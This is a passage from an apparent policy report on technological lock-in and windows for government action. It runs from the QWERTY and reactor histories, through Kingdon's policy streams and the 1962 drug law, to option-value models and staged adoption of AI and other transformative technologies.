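*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin, 2001), a largely favourable review of their work, goes through their objections to the typing trials. The Navy's main study, from 1944, retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and gave 18 others extra training on QWERTY. It measured the Dvorak group's progress from the first day to the last, but the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four days to the average of the last four, which would have hidden some of their improvement.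 Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies, and Liebowitz and Margolis strongly suspected that he helped to run the trial. His own 1936 book compared students of different ages and abilities and had no control group.

In 1956 Earle Strong ran a more careful trial for the General Services Administration, a US government agency. He concluded that retraining typists on Dvorak's keyboard had no advantage over further training on QWERTY and would never pay for itself. Liebowitz and Margolis think his study had flaws too. Dvorak's supporters accuse the pair of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

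Later ergonomic research makes the Navy's result look implausible. Puffert reports that in the studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite, Dvorak's keyboard has an advantage of at most 2% to 6%. A typist who became 4% faster but lost 100 hours of work while learning would need about 2,500 hours of typing to break even, which is more than a year of full-time typing. An office manager who kept QWERTY probably made a sensible decision.

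That still leaves the question of how QWERTY won. Puffert observes that Liebowitz and Margolis never dealt with David's argument about typing schools. They suggested that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did while QWERTY was becoming dominant.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) tries to separate the question of path dependence from that of market failure. To establish path dependence, he argues, a historian has to show that several stable outcomes were possible at some point, and that people settled on one of them for reasons that had little to do with the consequences now at issue. Anyone who claims that the market failed must also show that the feedback prevented prices from guiding people to a better outcome.

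The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked David why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't found it profitable to change keyboards. David considers the test circular, because the company can only judge what is profitable given the typists and machines it has inherited. He also asks why sceptics shouldn't have to prove that markets end up close to the best result. His logic is sound, but it offers little help to a government deciding what to do today. A more useful test for that decision is to compare the cost of switching now with the benefit of having switched, and by this test QWERTY is a poor candidate for replacement.

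### A reactor for submarines

Nuclear power is a more consequential case, in which a government made the early choice. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) applies the theory of competing technologies to the history of the light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water to cool its core. In the late 1950s engineers could choose from about a dozen types of reactor, including serious rivals that used heavy water or a combination of gas and graphite, and none was clearly superior. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International.

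The US Navy had chosen light water reactors for its submarines, so its engineers gained experience with that design early. By the time electricity companies began to buy reactors in large numbers, light water's lead was too great for rival designs to overcome. This history fits David's requirements for path dependence fairly well, because several designs were feasible and the Navy chose one for reasons separate from the future of civilian electricity.

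It is much less certain that the world ended up with a worse reactor. Cowan reports that light water has a reputation as the inferior technology. The Understanding Society blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further and claims that light water blocked designs that were both safer and cheaper. But no such design has a comparable operating record. If technologies improve with use, the performance of an undeveloped rival understates what it could have become, while its blueprints don't show the faults that use would have revealed. Liebowitz and Margolis maintain that nobody has satisfactorily documented any case of lock-in to an inferior technology, and the evidence on light water probably can't settle whether they are right.

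The case of light water reactors shows that lock-in can exist at one level and not at another. These reactors dominate nuclear power, but nuclear power shares the electricity market with coal, hydropower and other sources.

Understanding Society lists commercial, institutional and regulatory reasons why light-water reactors persisted, and connects their persistence with *technological momentum*, a term from historian Thomas Hughes. In Hughes's account, society shapes a technological system most when it is young, and the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. The metaphor is less absolute than "lock-in", since enough force can still slow or divert a heavy moving body.

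### When should a government enter the contest?

In *Standards battles and public policy*, the economists Cabral and Kretschmer add a policymaker to Arthur's model. One of two standards suits more than half of all users, but the policymaker doesn't know which. The policymaker can intervene once, by making the next few adopters take a particular standard. In practice, this might mean a subsidy or a large government order.

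A policymaker who cares only about present users should immediately support a standard that has a large lead, so that new users join the larger network. One who cares only about future users should wait until the leading standard is about to become locked in, then give the trailing standard enough support to halve the lead.

Helping the technology that is behind delays the outcome, which is worthwhile because every adoption provides information about what users prefer. The leader is probably ahead for a good reason. If it is better, it will probably win anyway, and if it isn't, the delay gives users more time to reveal that.

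Even a perfectly timed intervention may bring only a modest benefit. Suppose that 52% of users prefer the better standard and that a lead of 21 users decides the contest. Under Cabral and Kretschmer's equations, the better standard wins about 84% of the time without intervention. If a policymaker waits until either standard leads by 20 and then cuts that lead to 10, the figure rises to about 89%. This calculation ignores the cost of intervening and assumes that the policymaker knows the exact threshold. Cabral and Kretschmer suggest that a policymaker of intermediate patience may do best to support neither standard.

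The main example is second-generation mobile telephony. The European Commission imposed a common standard early, while American regulators let several compete. Europeans adopted mobile phones faster at first and could use them more easily away from home, but these advantages later faded. The American approach produced more knowledge that benefited later users. Both of the competing third-generation standards used CDMA, the technology that had survived the American competition.

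Government orders can have such effects unintentionally. In the mid-1970s the US Air Force needed about sixty cargo and tanker aircraft, and most people expected it to buy from Boeing. It chose a military version of McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 instead, which kept the DC-10 in production longer.

A government's patience should also depend on how long the technology is likely to last. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which a policymaker in the 1950s could expect to serve many future viewers, with digital audio tape, which better storage devices were likely to replace soon.

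### Why politics entrenches more strongly

In Cabral and Kretschmer's model, the policymaker acts once and then leaves. Real governments write laws and set up agencies, which Pierson argues are even harder to change than technologies in a market.

One reason is that people can't easily leave. A citizen who dislikes a law generally has to obey it, whereas an employee with an annoying boss can look for another job. Few public agencies have rivals that could take away their customers, while an inefficient company has to worry about competitors. Mistakes are also harder to recognise in politics. Politics has no equivalent of a price to show that something is going wrong, years may pass between a decision and its effects, and people tend to filter out evidence that contradicts their worldview.

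Politicians also have little incentive to deal with distant problems. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension scheme. Stockman replied that he wouldn't waste political capital on "some other guy's problem". And most political institutions take decisions under rules that favour the status quo.

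Pierson supports this argument with examples but does not measure whether policies outlast technologies. Political authority can also make change easier. A government can order every driver on Arthur's island to switch sides on the same night, which no individual driver could achieve. Politics may therefore make changes rarer but more sweeping.

Technologies and rules can also entrench each other, as the density along Los Angeles's old streetcar lines suggests. People who later wanted to change those neighbourhoods had to deal with the buildings, the residents and the law.

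### What could lock in with AI?

The rapid turnover among leading AI models is weak evidence about how hard it would be to change the general approach, which is to train very large neural networks on specialised chips. Arthur treats successive versions of a product as variants of one technology. In 1904, buyers could choose among dozens of versions of the steam car alone, while steam and petrol were still competing. What engineers learn from one AI model often helps them, and sometimes their competitors, to build the next. A completely different approach would have to start without that experience.

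Data centres are sunk capital, but each can run many different models, so they don't tie anyone to a particular one. Their owners benefit from continued demand for computing, whoever supplies the software. If Puffert is right about durable equipment, the chips alone should cause only temporary lock-in. However, the chips, buildings and power connections wear out at different times, as rails and wheels do, so owners have a reason to buy new chips that suit the existing site and software. Utilities and local governments that rely on the income may also come to defend the sites.

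Firms and public agencies may depend little on any one AI supplier and still come to depend heavily on AI. A company that reaches a model over the internet can often switch suppliers by changing some code and repeating its tests. Returning to work without AI could be much harder, especially if the company has stopped training junior staff. A public agency faces the same difficulty, along with long contracts and procurement rules of the kind Pierson describes. Finding out how far this dependence has gone requires evidence other than how often models are replaced.

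Network effects among users look fairly weak now. A person who asks an AI system for help with a letter gains little if a neighbour uses the same system. The effects would be stronger if AI systems from different companies had to exchange information and transact with one another. The systems would then need common standards, which could outlast many generations of models. Cabral and Kretschmer's analysis of a patient policymaker would apply better to such standards than to competition between this year's models.

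Publishing a model's weights (the numbers it acquires in training) creates a different problem, because once others have made copies, nobody can reliably recall them all. Anyone with a copy can run the model. In this report's terms, the developer has passed a point of no return for access to that model. This differs from lock-in, because every user could stop using the model at any time. Published weights may even reduce lock-in by giving customers an alternative to a single supplier. But a government can't rely on a better model to displace a dangerous old one, since the few people who want the old one can keep it.

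The earlier model of leverage used a single rate of entrenchment, but for AI the rate probably differs greatly between the models themselves and what people build around them. Each new model gives governments another chance to require better testing or safer design, much as each new generation of cars let them require cleaner engines. A testing rule that arrives a year late can still cover most of the models people will use afterwards, provided no earlier model has done irreparable harm. Governments get far fewer chances to decide where power stations go, or whether an agency keeps enough trained staff to manage without AI.

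## What opens and closes a window, and can it be recognised in time?

Governments can also get a second chance for reasons that have little to do with the technology. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the conditions and had its own bomb by 1949. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) recounts that effective treaties emerged only after two decades of escalation and the near-miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nuclear weapons were far more entrenched by then than in 1946, yet the two governments could agree on limits that they couldn't agree on before.

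The later treaties restricted testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals, but they left the bombs under national control and did not revive the original offer. Such gains can also lapse. When the New START treaty expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia had no binding arms control agreement for the first time in over fifty years.

The earlier model of leverage has a single peak because it leaves out politics. Suppose leverage also depends on how willing people in authority are to act, and that this willingness is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 after a shock. These numbers, like the others in the model, are invented. With the starting rates, the best time to act without a shock is still after 4.6 years, but leverage is then only 0.047. A shock in year 12 raises it to 0.18, nearly four times as much, although 70% of the technology is by then closed to change. Even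 a shock in year 25 would raise leverage slightly above the early peak.

### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account of these windows comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on 247 interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his theory as saying that there are three separate streams of activity, and that a *policy window* is a brief opportunity for people to bring them together.

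The *problem stream* contains the conditions that officials have come to believe they should address. People tolerate many bad conditions for years, until a statistic, a report or a disaster changes their minds. In the *policy stream*, civil servants, academics and other specialists circulate proposals, revise them and discard those that look unworkable. The *politics stream* includes elections, changes of minister, the national mood and pressure from organised groups. *Policy entrepreneurs*, Kingdon's term for people who try to join the streams, put their time and reputation behind a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

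Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention tends to lurch to another problem before anyone can develop a solution from scratch, so somebody may need to have produced the solution beforehand. This is why policymaking often fails to follow the sequence that textbooks often describe, in which officials identify a problem, work out solutions and choose the best. Cairney and Zahariadis add that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can use them.

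According to a summary of Kingdon published by the Commons Library, a window can close when the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people conclude that nothing will happen, or no single alternative emerges. A window also closes when the problem merely seems fixed, so a government that wants to avoid a strong measure can close the window by quickly passing a weak one.

Kingdon's windows are narrower than the windows of leverage discussed so far, because a new law gives people influence over a technology only if it affects what engineers build or how people use the technology. They are also much easier to identify afterwards. An analyst who finds windows by looking for new laws will miss those that closed without one, and so will conclude that windows produce laws.

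### Critical junctures and focusing events

Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen tried to avoid this mistake in their 2007 article *The Study of Critical Junctures*. They define a critical juncture as a period that is short compared with how long its effects last, and in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. A juncture need not produce change. If leaders could have reformed an institution but decided not to, historians should still count that as a juncture and reconstruct the options the leaders actually had.

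Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture concerns a particular institution. A crisis might make drug safety law easy to change while leaving patent law as rigid as before, so it is rarely accurate to say that everything is open to change.

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected the American political agenda, mainly using congressional testimony and news coverage. Severe events attracted attention, but the response depended heavily on who had already organised around the hazard. Seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for research and safer buildings. No comparable group of experts pressed Congress to prevent hurricane damage, so hearings after hurricanes tended to focus on relief.

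The Exxon Valdez oil spill is an example of a shock that ended a deadlock. Congress had argued since the mid-1970s about who should pay for spills. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

A shock can also lead people to create an institution nobody had planned. In 1988 a graduate student accidentally released the Morris worm, a self-copying program that halted about 10% of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency was watching for such an event, and the American defence research agency responded by creating the first computer emergency response team. The centre advises AI regulators to invest in monitoring early instead of waiting for a similar incident.

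A frightening event may help people who want to slow a technology down, but it can also speed the technology up if it makes people afraid of a rival. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared what Soviet rockets could now do. Congress responded within a year by putting large sums into science education, and the two countries began to race each other into space.

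### How thalidomide changed American drug law

American drug law in 1960 rested on a 1938 act. A manufacturer had to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked, and could sell it if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not act within 60 days, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012) explains. A disaster had shaped that act too. Congress took three two-year terms to pass it, and the section on new drugs was added after a poisonous medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed about a hundred people in 1937. The section came in "almost accidentally", as Theodore Ellenbogen told the historian Richard McFadyen in the National Library of Medicine's interview *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974).

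Ellenbogen was the lawyer who drafted drug bills for the government department that included the FDA. He recalled that the department had been considering new rules long before Senator Estes Kefauver proposed any, and that he had written a large bill covering drugs, food, cosmetics and medical devices. Kefauver had begun hearings in 1959 because he thought patients were paying too much for medicines. Officials who testified described some of the department's ideas, including requiring proof that a drug works, before the administration had formally approved them. Kefauver put these ideas into his own bill. Ellenbogen believed that the senator then did his best to keep the administration from submitting a rival one.

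This is one participant's memory from more than a decade later, in a transcript he edited himself. McFadyen suspected that Kefauver's hearings had pushed the department to act, which Ellenbogen denied. Either way, much of the eventual law was already written before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold in 46 countries by the late 1950s, and some doctors recommended it for morning sickness. The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in 1960 to sell it, but Frances Kelsey, a medical officer there, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. On 20 November 1961 the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz said publicly that he suspected thalidomide was causing severe malformations in newborn babies, and by March 1962 many countries had banned it. *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the number of affected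 babies worldwide at more than 10,000.

Congress still did not act. Kefauver later said that his bill was losing momentum, and in July 1962 he alerted the press to thalidomide's effects to revive it. Capital & Main dates the Washington Post's front-page article about Kelsey to 15 July, almost eight months after Lenz's announcement. Kefauver therefore helped create the focusing event, since he and the journalists turned a harm that specialists already knew about into an American political problem.

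Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 patients in what counted as clinical trials. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and the FDA linked 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to the drug.

On 1 August, President Kennedy asked Congress to pass an administration bill, according to Real Time 1960s' *President Proposes Stronger Drug Laws*. Congressional leaders had been considering rival bills for months and now quickly agreed on a compromise. Both houses passed it unanimously. Kennedy signed it on 10 October, 87 days after the Washington Post's article.

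TIME's *Medicine* (1962), published the following week, credited national shock rather than Kefauver's three years of investigation. McFadyen's introduction to the interview likewise concludes that Congress would probably have passed nothing without the tragedy. But the shock alone doesn't explain the speed. Because Congress already had the drafts, it could vote within three months, whereas the 1938 act had taken years.

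Having a draft ready didn't get Kefauver everything he wanted. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* notes that the price controls in his original bill did not survive, and by 11 August The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) was already complaining that the bill would be only a shadow of what he had intended. Thalidomide had frightened the public about drug safety but gave people no new reason to worry about drug prices.

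The thalidomide disaster was weak evidence for requiring manufacturers to prove that their drugs are effective. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old law by asking about safety. The effectiveness rule passed largely because it was already in the drafts. People who prepare proposals in quiet years can thus influence which measures pass after a crisis, including measures that wouldn't have prevented it.

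The law had mixed results. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. Critics blamed the law for discouraging research, but the averages don't show how many of the missing drugs would have been useful. Funding was also a problem. Greene and Podolsky (2012), in *Reform, Regulation, and Pharmaceuticals*, describe the FDA of 1962 as "threadbare", and Distillations magazine reports that Congress has never provided the funds needed to carry out a major drug reform. A window may stay open long enough for Congress to pass a law but close before it funds enforcement.

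### A shock that moved too few votes

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. As in 1962, children had suffered, the public was horrified and the president wanted a stricter law. Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey drafted a proposal to extend background checks to more gun sales, and polls found that large majorities supported the idea. The proposal failed in the Senate in April 2013, when it won the vote by 54 to 46 but needed sixty votes to pass.

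In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) asks why some policies reach the agenda but are never adopted. In this case the problem was prominent and a solution was available, so the explanation lies mostly in the politics stream. Gun rights groups opposed even limited checks and could threaten senators' seats, and the Senate's rules let a minority block the proposal. The drug industry had less reason to keep fighting in 1962. TIME judged that the new law would make little difference to the best companies, whose standards were already high, and would mostly burden their weaker competitors. The compromise had also removed the price controls.

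Two cases can't prove that organised opposition was decisive, but they show why a campaigner should count votes as well as headlines before declaring a window open. A window can also be open in one place and closed in another. Connecticut and New York, for example, tightened their gun laws within months of the shooting. Congress eventually passed a narrower federal law in June 2022, after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas.

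### Can people inside a window tell?

Kefauver judged correctly that July 1962 was a good moment, but other officials have missed such moments. The World Health Organization later called February 2020 a lost month in the response to COVID-19, although there were early warning signs at the time.

Some people go much further and claim that the present is the most important time in history. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the "hinge of history". One reason is that humanity can now destroy itself but may later become safer, for instance by settling other planets. Another is that whoever first controls an AI more capable than any human might be able to lock in their values for ever.

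MacAskill argues that the claim is probably false. He first estimates how likely it is before considering the evidence. He thinks that people without special information should reason as if they were drawn at random from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a hundred million. If humanity settles even a small part of the galaxy and a trillion trillion people follow, the chance is one in a million trillion.

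If somebody deals a pack of cards in perfect order, the natural conclusion is that nobody shuffled it, even though a shuffle is just as unlikely to produce any other particular order. MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is suspicious in the same way, because faulty reasoning would explain so well why people believe it. People notice what is happening now more easily than what happened in the past or may happen later, and those who want governments to do more about extinction have a motive to overstate the danger.

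MacAskill then asks how strong the evidence would have to be. A *Bayes factor* measures how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A factor of 100 counts as decisive in ordinary research, but raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires a factor of about ten million. He doubts that informal arguments about future technology are anywhere near that strong.

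His other argument is historical. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, knew nothing about most threats to humanity's survival and held moral views that most people now reject. Such a person would have done more good by leaving money to people today than by spending it. If knowledge continues to improve, people alive today should expect their successors to be more influential too.

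MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, where a person can reach almost anyone else instantly. Economic growth is also too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. He considers rapid growth the best argument against his position, because a civilisation that invents things quickly is more likely to discover a decisive technology. But this argument would apply equally to the next few centuries, so it doesn't single out people alive now.

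Greg Lewis replied that the distant future is irrelevant, because people only need to compare the present with times to which they can pass resources, perhaps the next thousand years. MacAskill grants that this weaker claim is much more plausible, but still thinks today is unlikely to be the best moment in the millennium. Toby Ord, another philosopher, proposed a different starting probability for the claim. MacAskill objects that the result would depend heavily on which group of people one counts, and that the method would have led people to expect the most influential individuals to be in the past.

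Mogensen disputes the calculation. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that humanity will survive for a very long time, whereas Parfit thought the present decisive because survival was uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty changes the result. Suppose there is an even chance that either 10 or 1,000 people will ever live. Dividing one by the average population, 505, suggests that a random person has about a 0.2% chance of being the most influential. But the actual chance is half of 1/10 plus half of 1/1,000, or about 5%, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that only 10 people will ever live.

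In Mogensen's example, a 10% chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last generation makes the starting probability at least thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion, but it is still only about one in 77,000. Raising it to one in ten would take a Bayes factor of roughly 8,600, which is far less than ten million but far more than 100. If the claim is about a whole generation rather than a million individuals, a 10% chance of being the last generation gives at least a 10% chance of being the most influential one from now on, because no generation would follow it.

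Mogensen also thinks the historical argument makes the wrong comparison, because the choice between spending and investing depends on which would do more good now. If the benefits of both have risen equally over the centuries, the trend gives no reason to wait.

His criticism weakens MacAskill's confidence without showing that the hinge claim is true. The debate has less bearing on windows for a single technology, which involve much smaller claims. Suppose a reformer expects one quarter-year in the next 25 years to be the best time to change a particular law. Each of the 100 quarters starts with a 1% chance, so a Bayes factor of about 100 is enough to reach even odds. A national scandal, a finished bill and a sympathetic president might together provide evidence that strong, though they could never show that the quarter was the most important in human history.

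### Last chances that came round again

MacAskill uses Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin in ancient China, to show how the present can seem uniquely important. Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the rival states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He warned that if the ruler let it pass, nobody would be able to annex their territories afterwards. Qin unified China in 221 BC. Its dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later and several of the old kingdoms reappeared, but by 202 BC the founder of the Han dynasty had united the country again. The ruler took Li Si's advice, so nobody knows what would have happened if he had waited, but the opportunity was clearly not unique.

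Many politicians and campaigners presented the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009 as the last chance for a global agreement. It ended without a binding treaty, but governments adopted the Paris Agreement six years later. The warning was wrong about diplomacy, although greenhouse gases had kept building up, so the problem was bigger by the time governments agreed, as with the Baruch Plan. The Paris Agreement also let each country set its own target. People who say that a window is closing should make clear whether they mean that agreement will become impossible or that delay will make it less valuable.

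These examples don't show how often such claims fail. Failed predictions are easy to collect, and a correct warning may look exaggerated afterwards if people acted on it and prevented the harm.

A forecast of closure can be tested only if it names the action needed, who could take it, a date and a result that would prove the forecast wrong. A statement that "time is running out" names none of these, so no observation could refute it. A planner might instead forecast an 80% chance that, if the council does not buy a road corridor by 2030, the same land will cost at least five times as much in 2035, after inflation. If the council buys the land, similar corridors that nobody bought can provide a comparison. If the planner makes many such forecasts, about four-fifths of those given an 80% chance should come true.

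False alarms do harm too. They can lead governments to pass bad rules in a hurry, and in Li Si's case the urgent measure was a war. They also make people less likely to heed the next warning. Suppose people heed half of all warnings, acting on a true one gains 100, and acting on a false one loses 20. Suppose also that each false alarm, heeded or not, loses 10 in credibility. If p is the chance that the window is closing, a warning has an expected gain of 50p and an expected loss of 20(1 − p), so it is worth giving if p is above about 29%.

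If the unnecessary measure would waste 100 instead of 20, the threshold rises to about 55%. So a campaigner can reasonably raise the alarm at less than even odds when the proposed measure would waste little or is easy to reverse, but needs much better evidence to demand one that would waste a lot. Stating the odds should also limit the damage to credibility if the window stays open, because someone who gave a 30% chance of closure has less to explain than someone who announced the last chance.

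## When is it worth acting before a point of no return?

A planner may be right that land for a road will soon cost five times as much and still be wrong to buy it, because the city may never need the road. A closing window is only part of the case for acting early. People who want governments to restrain a technology before its harms are certain usually rely on four claims:

- The harm would be irreversible.
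- Anyone who waits will lose the power to prevent it.
- Acting early costs less than the expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.
- People can undo the early action if it proves unnecessary.

Evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the others. Lead permanently damaged children's brains, for example, but for decades governments could have prevented further harm by taking it out of petrol. Each year of delay mainly harmed the children growing up at the time. By contrast, a developer that publishes a model's weights loses the power to withhold them in an afternoon, even if nobody ever misuses them.

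The word "irreversible" is also too broad, since it applies even to an hour spent in traffic. For a decision about technology, it matters whether people are likely to want to go back later, and how much they would lose if they couldn't.

### Option value on both sides

Economists studying wilderness worked out the value of keeping a choice open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that development would change permanently, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. They concluded that planners who expect to learn more have a stronger reason to leave the land alone, even if they don't mind risk and care only about the average result.

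Suppose a dam would earn 4 in its first ten years. After that, it will either be worth 20, with probability 0.6, or cause a loss of 20, with probability 0.4, because people will have come to value the valley it drowned. Building now is worth 4 + 12 − 8 = 8 on average. A planner who expects to know no more in ten years should build now, since building later would be worth only 12 − 8 = 4. But a planner who expects to know the answer by then can wait and build only if the dam will be worth 20, which gives an average value of 0.6 × 20 = 12.

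The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of leaving the valley alone from 4 to 12. Arrow and Fisher called this extra 8 *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

The argument works only if the information arrives during the delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. If the only way to learn about the dam is to build it, the planner learns nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1989) notes in *Information and the concept of option value* that some of the results also change when planners can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. That matters for technology because a company can usually release a product to some people first.

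Spending on prevention can be irreversible too. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet, which is expensive to build and hard to use for anything else. Economists have a parallel theory, associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, about companies considering investments they can't recover. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two theories are related. Such a company has a reason to wait, and so does a government about to make industry buy equipment it may not need. Pindyck and Charles Kolstad both examined the tension between this irreversibility and that of environmental damage.

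For example, suppose a pollutant has an even chance of being harmful, and filters against it cost 10. If the government waits a year to find out, it will buy the filters only if the pollutant is harmful, but by then the pollutant will have done damage of 8. Waiting costs 0.5 × (10 + 8) = 9 on average, which is less than buying now. If the pollutant lingers in the soil and a year of it does damage of 14, waiting costs 12 on average and the government should buy now. If the government could resell unneeded filters for 6, buying now would cost 7 on average, which is less than waiting in either case.

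Uncertainty therefore favours whichever option is easier to reverse, so it does not always justify "better safe than sorry". A government has to compare the two options to find out which is easier to reverse.

### Act, wait or build capacity

Option value is worth little to a government that won't be able to use the option. Consider a technology that is harmful with probability 0.2, in which case the loss is 100. Restraining it now costs 10 and prevents the harm. If the government waits, it will learn the truth. Should the technology be harmful, the government can still restrain it with probability q, at a cost of 15. Otherwise it suffers the full loss. On average, waiting costs

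0.2 × [15q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 17q

Waiting costs less than 10 only if q is above 0.59. At q = 0.3, waiting costs 14.9, so the government should restrain the technology now, even though there is an 80% chance that it is harmless.

The government's third choice is to spend 2 now on inspectors, legal powers and agreements with other countries, so that it would be better able to act later. If this raises q to 0.8, the total cost is 2 + 6.4 = 8.4, which beats both restraint and waiting. If it raises q only to 0.5, the total is 13.5 and restraint is again the best choice. Building capacity beats restraint only if it raises q above 0.71.

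The value of q is the chance of learning the truth in time multiplied by the chance of being able to act on it, so an early warning system is a poor investment for a government that can't respond to the warnings. If those chances are 0.5 and 0.6, q is 0.3. Perfect monitoring would raise q only to 0.6, and the government's total cost would be 11.8, more than the cost of restraint.

The table varies the probability of harm and keeps the other numbers the same.

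| Probability of harm | Wait (q = 0.3) | Restrain now | Build capacity (q = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 10% | 7.5 | 10 | 5.2 |
| 20% | 14.9 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 40% | 29.8 | 10 | 14.8 |

Capacity, in this case the inspectors, is the cheapest choice when the probability of harm is between about 5% and 25%. Two officials who put that probability at 6% and 24% should therefore both vote for the inspectors.

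That agreement disappears if the possible loss is much larger. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, and its probability is again 0.2, capacity beats restraint only if it raises q above 99.7%. So people who think a technology could end civilisation are consistent when they reject a plan to prepare now and act later, unless the preparation is almost certain to work. But the same standard applies to their own proposal, and the example assumes that early restraint always works. With a loss of 10,000, a 5% chance that restraint fails adds 100 to its expected loss.

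### How slowly should a risky technology spread?

Governments can also allow a technology in some parts of the economy before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model this choice for a technology that every industry could use and that improves faster than the one it replaces. It may also have harmful uses that nobody has discovered yet. If these come to light, which they call a disaster, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to give it up. For instance, they suggest that schools might be unable to stop using AI language models even after finding that the models harm learning.

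In the model, a planner decides when each industry should adopt. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the chance of a disaster is 20% at the start, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive, the chance falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. An industry should adopt once

gain today > μ × λ × η × loss if stuck

Here μ is the current probability that the technology has such harmful uses, λ is the yearly rate at which they would be discovered, and η is the chance that the industry would then be stuck with it. The planner should first allow the technology in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, and admit the others faster as the danger decreases.

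Acemoglu and Lensman find that a technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2% a year. The new one should reach every industry after about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, but after almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

One reason is the assumption that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable system is more dangerous when people misuse it. Another is that when a technology's benefits keep growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small share of the total.

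Solving their equations for the years in between shows that the faster technology should enter its first industries after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18. After about 22 years, the slower technology should be in more industries than the faster one, and by year 40 it should be in 78% of them, compared with 30% for the faster one. Caution also has little downside at first in this example, because early adopters gain little from a new technology that starts out no better than the old one.

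The result depends on damages being large, and in the example a disaster does damage worth between one and five times an industry's output. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it faster, although the planner should still proceed gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain all the numbers are, and add that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else can prevent misuse. Their model supports caution about technologies that could do more harm than good, but it can't be used to determine whether AI is one of them.

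In the model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. For example, a social media platform could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy. A tax tailored to each industry would correct this, but the government would need detailed knowledge of the possible damage. A simpler policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has a record of safety elsewhere. The paper calls this a regulatory sandbox, although it differs from the supervised trials in the EU's AI Act.

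Other economists studying different problems have also arrived at limited trials. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator who doesn't know what a developer is privately learning about a technology's harms. They favour leaving research untaxed up to a fixed limit, so that the developer keeps its full incentive to respond to bad news. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that the regulator either release a system immediately or run a trial first, then release or withdraw the system based on the trial's results.

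### What if people learn only by using it?

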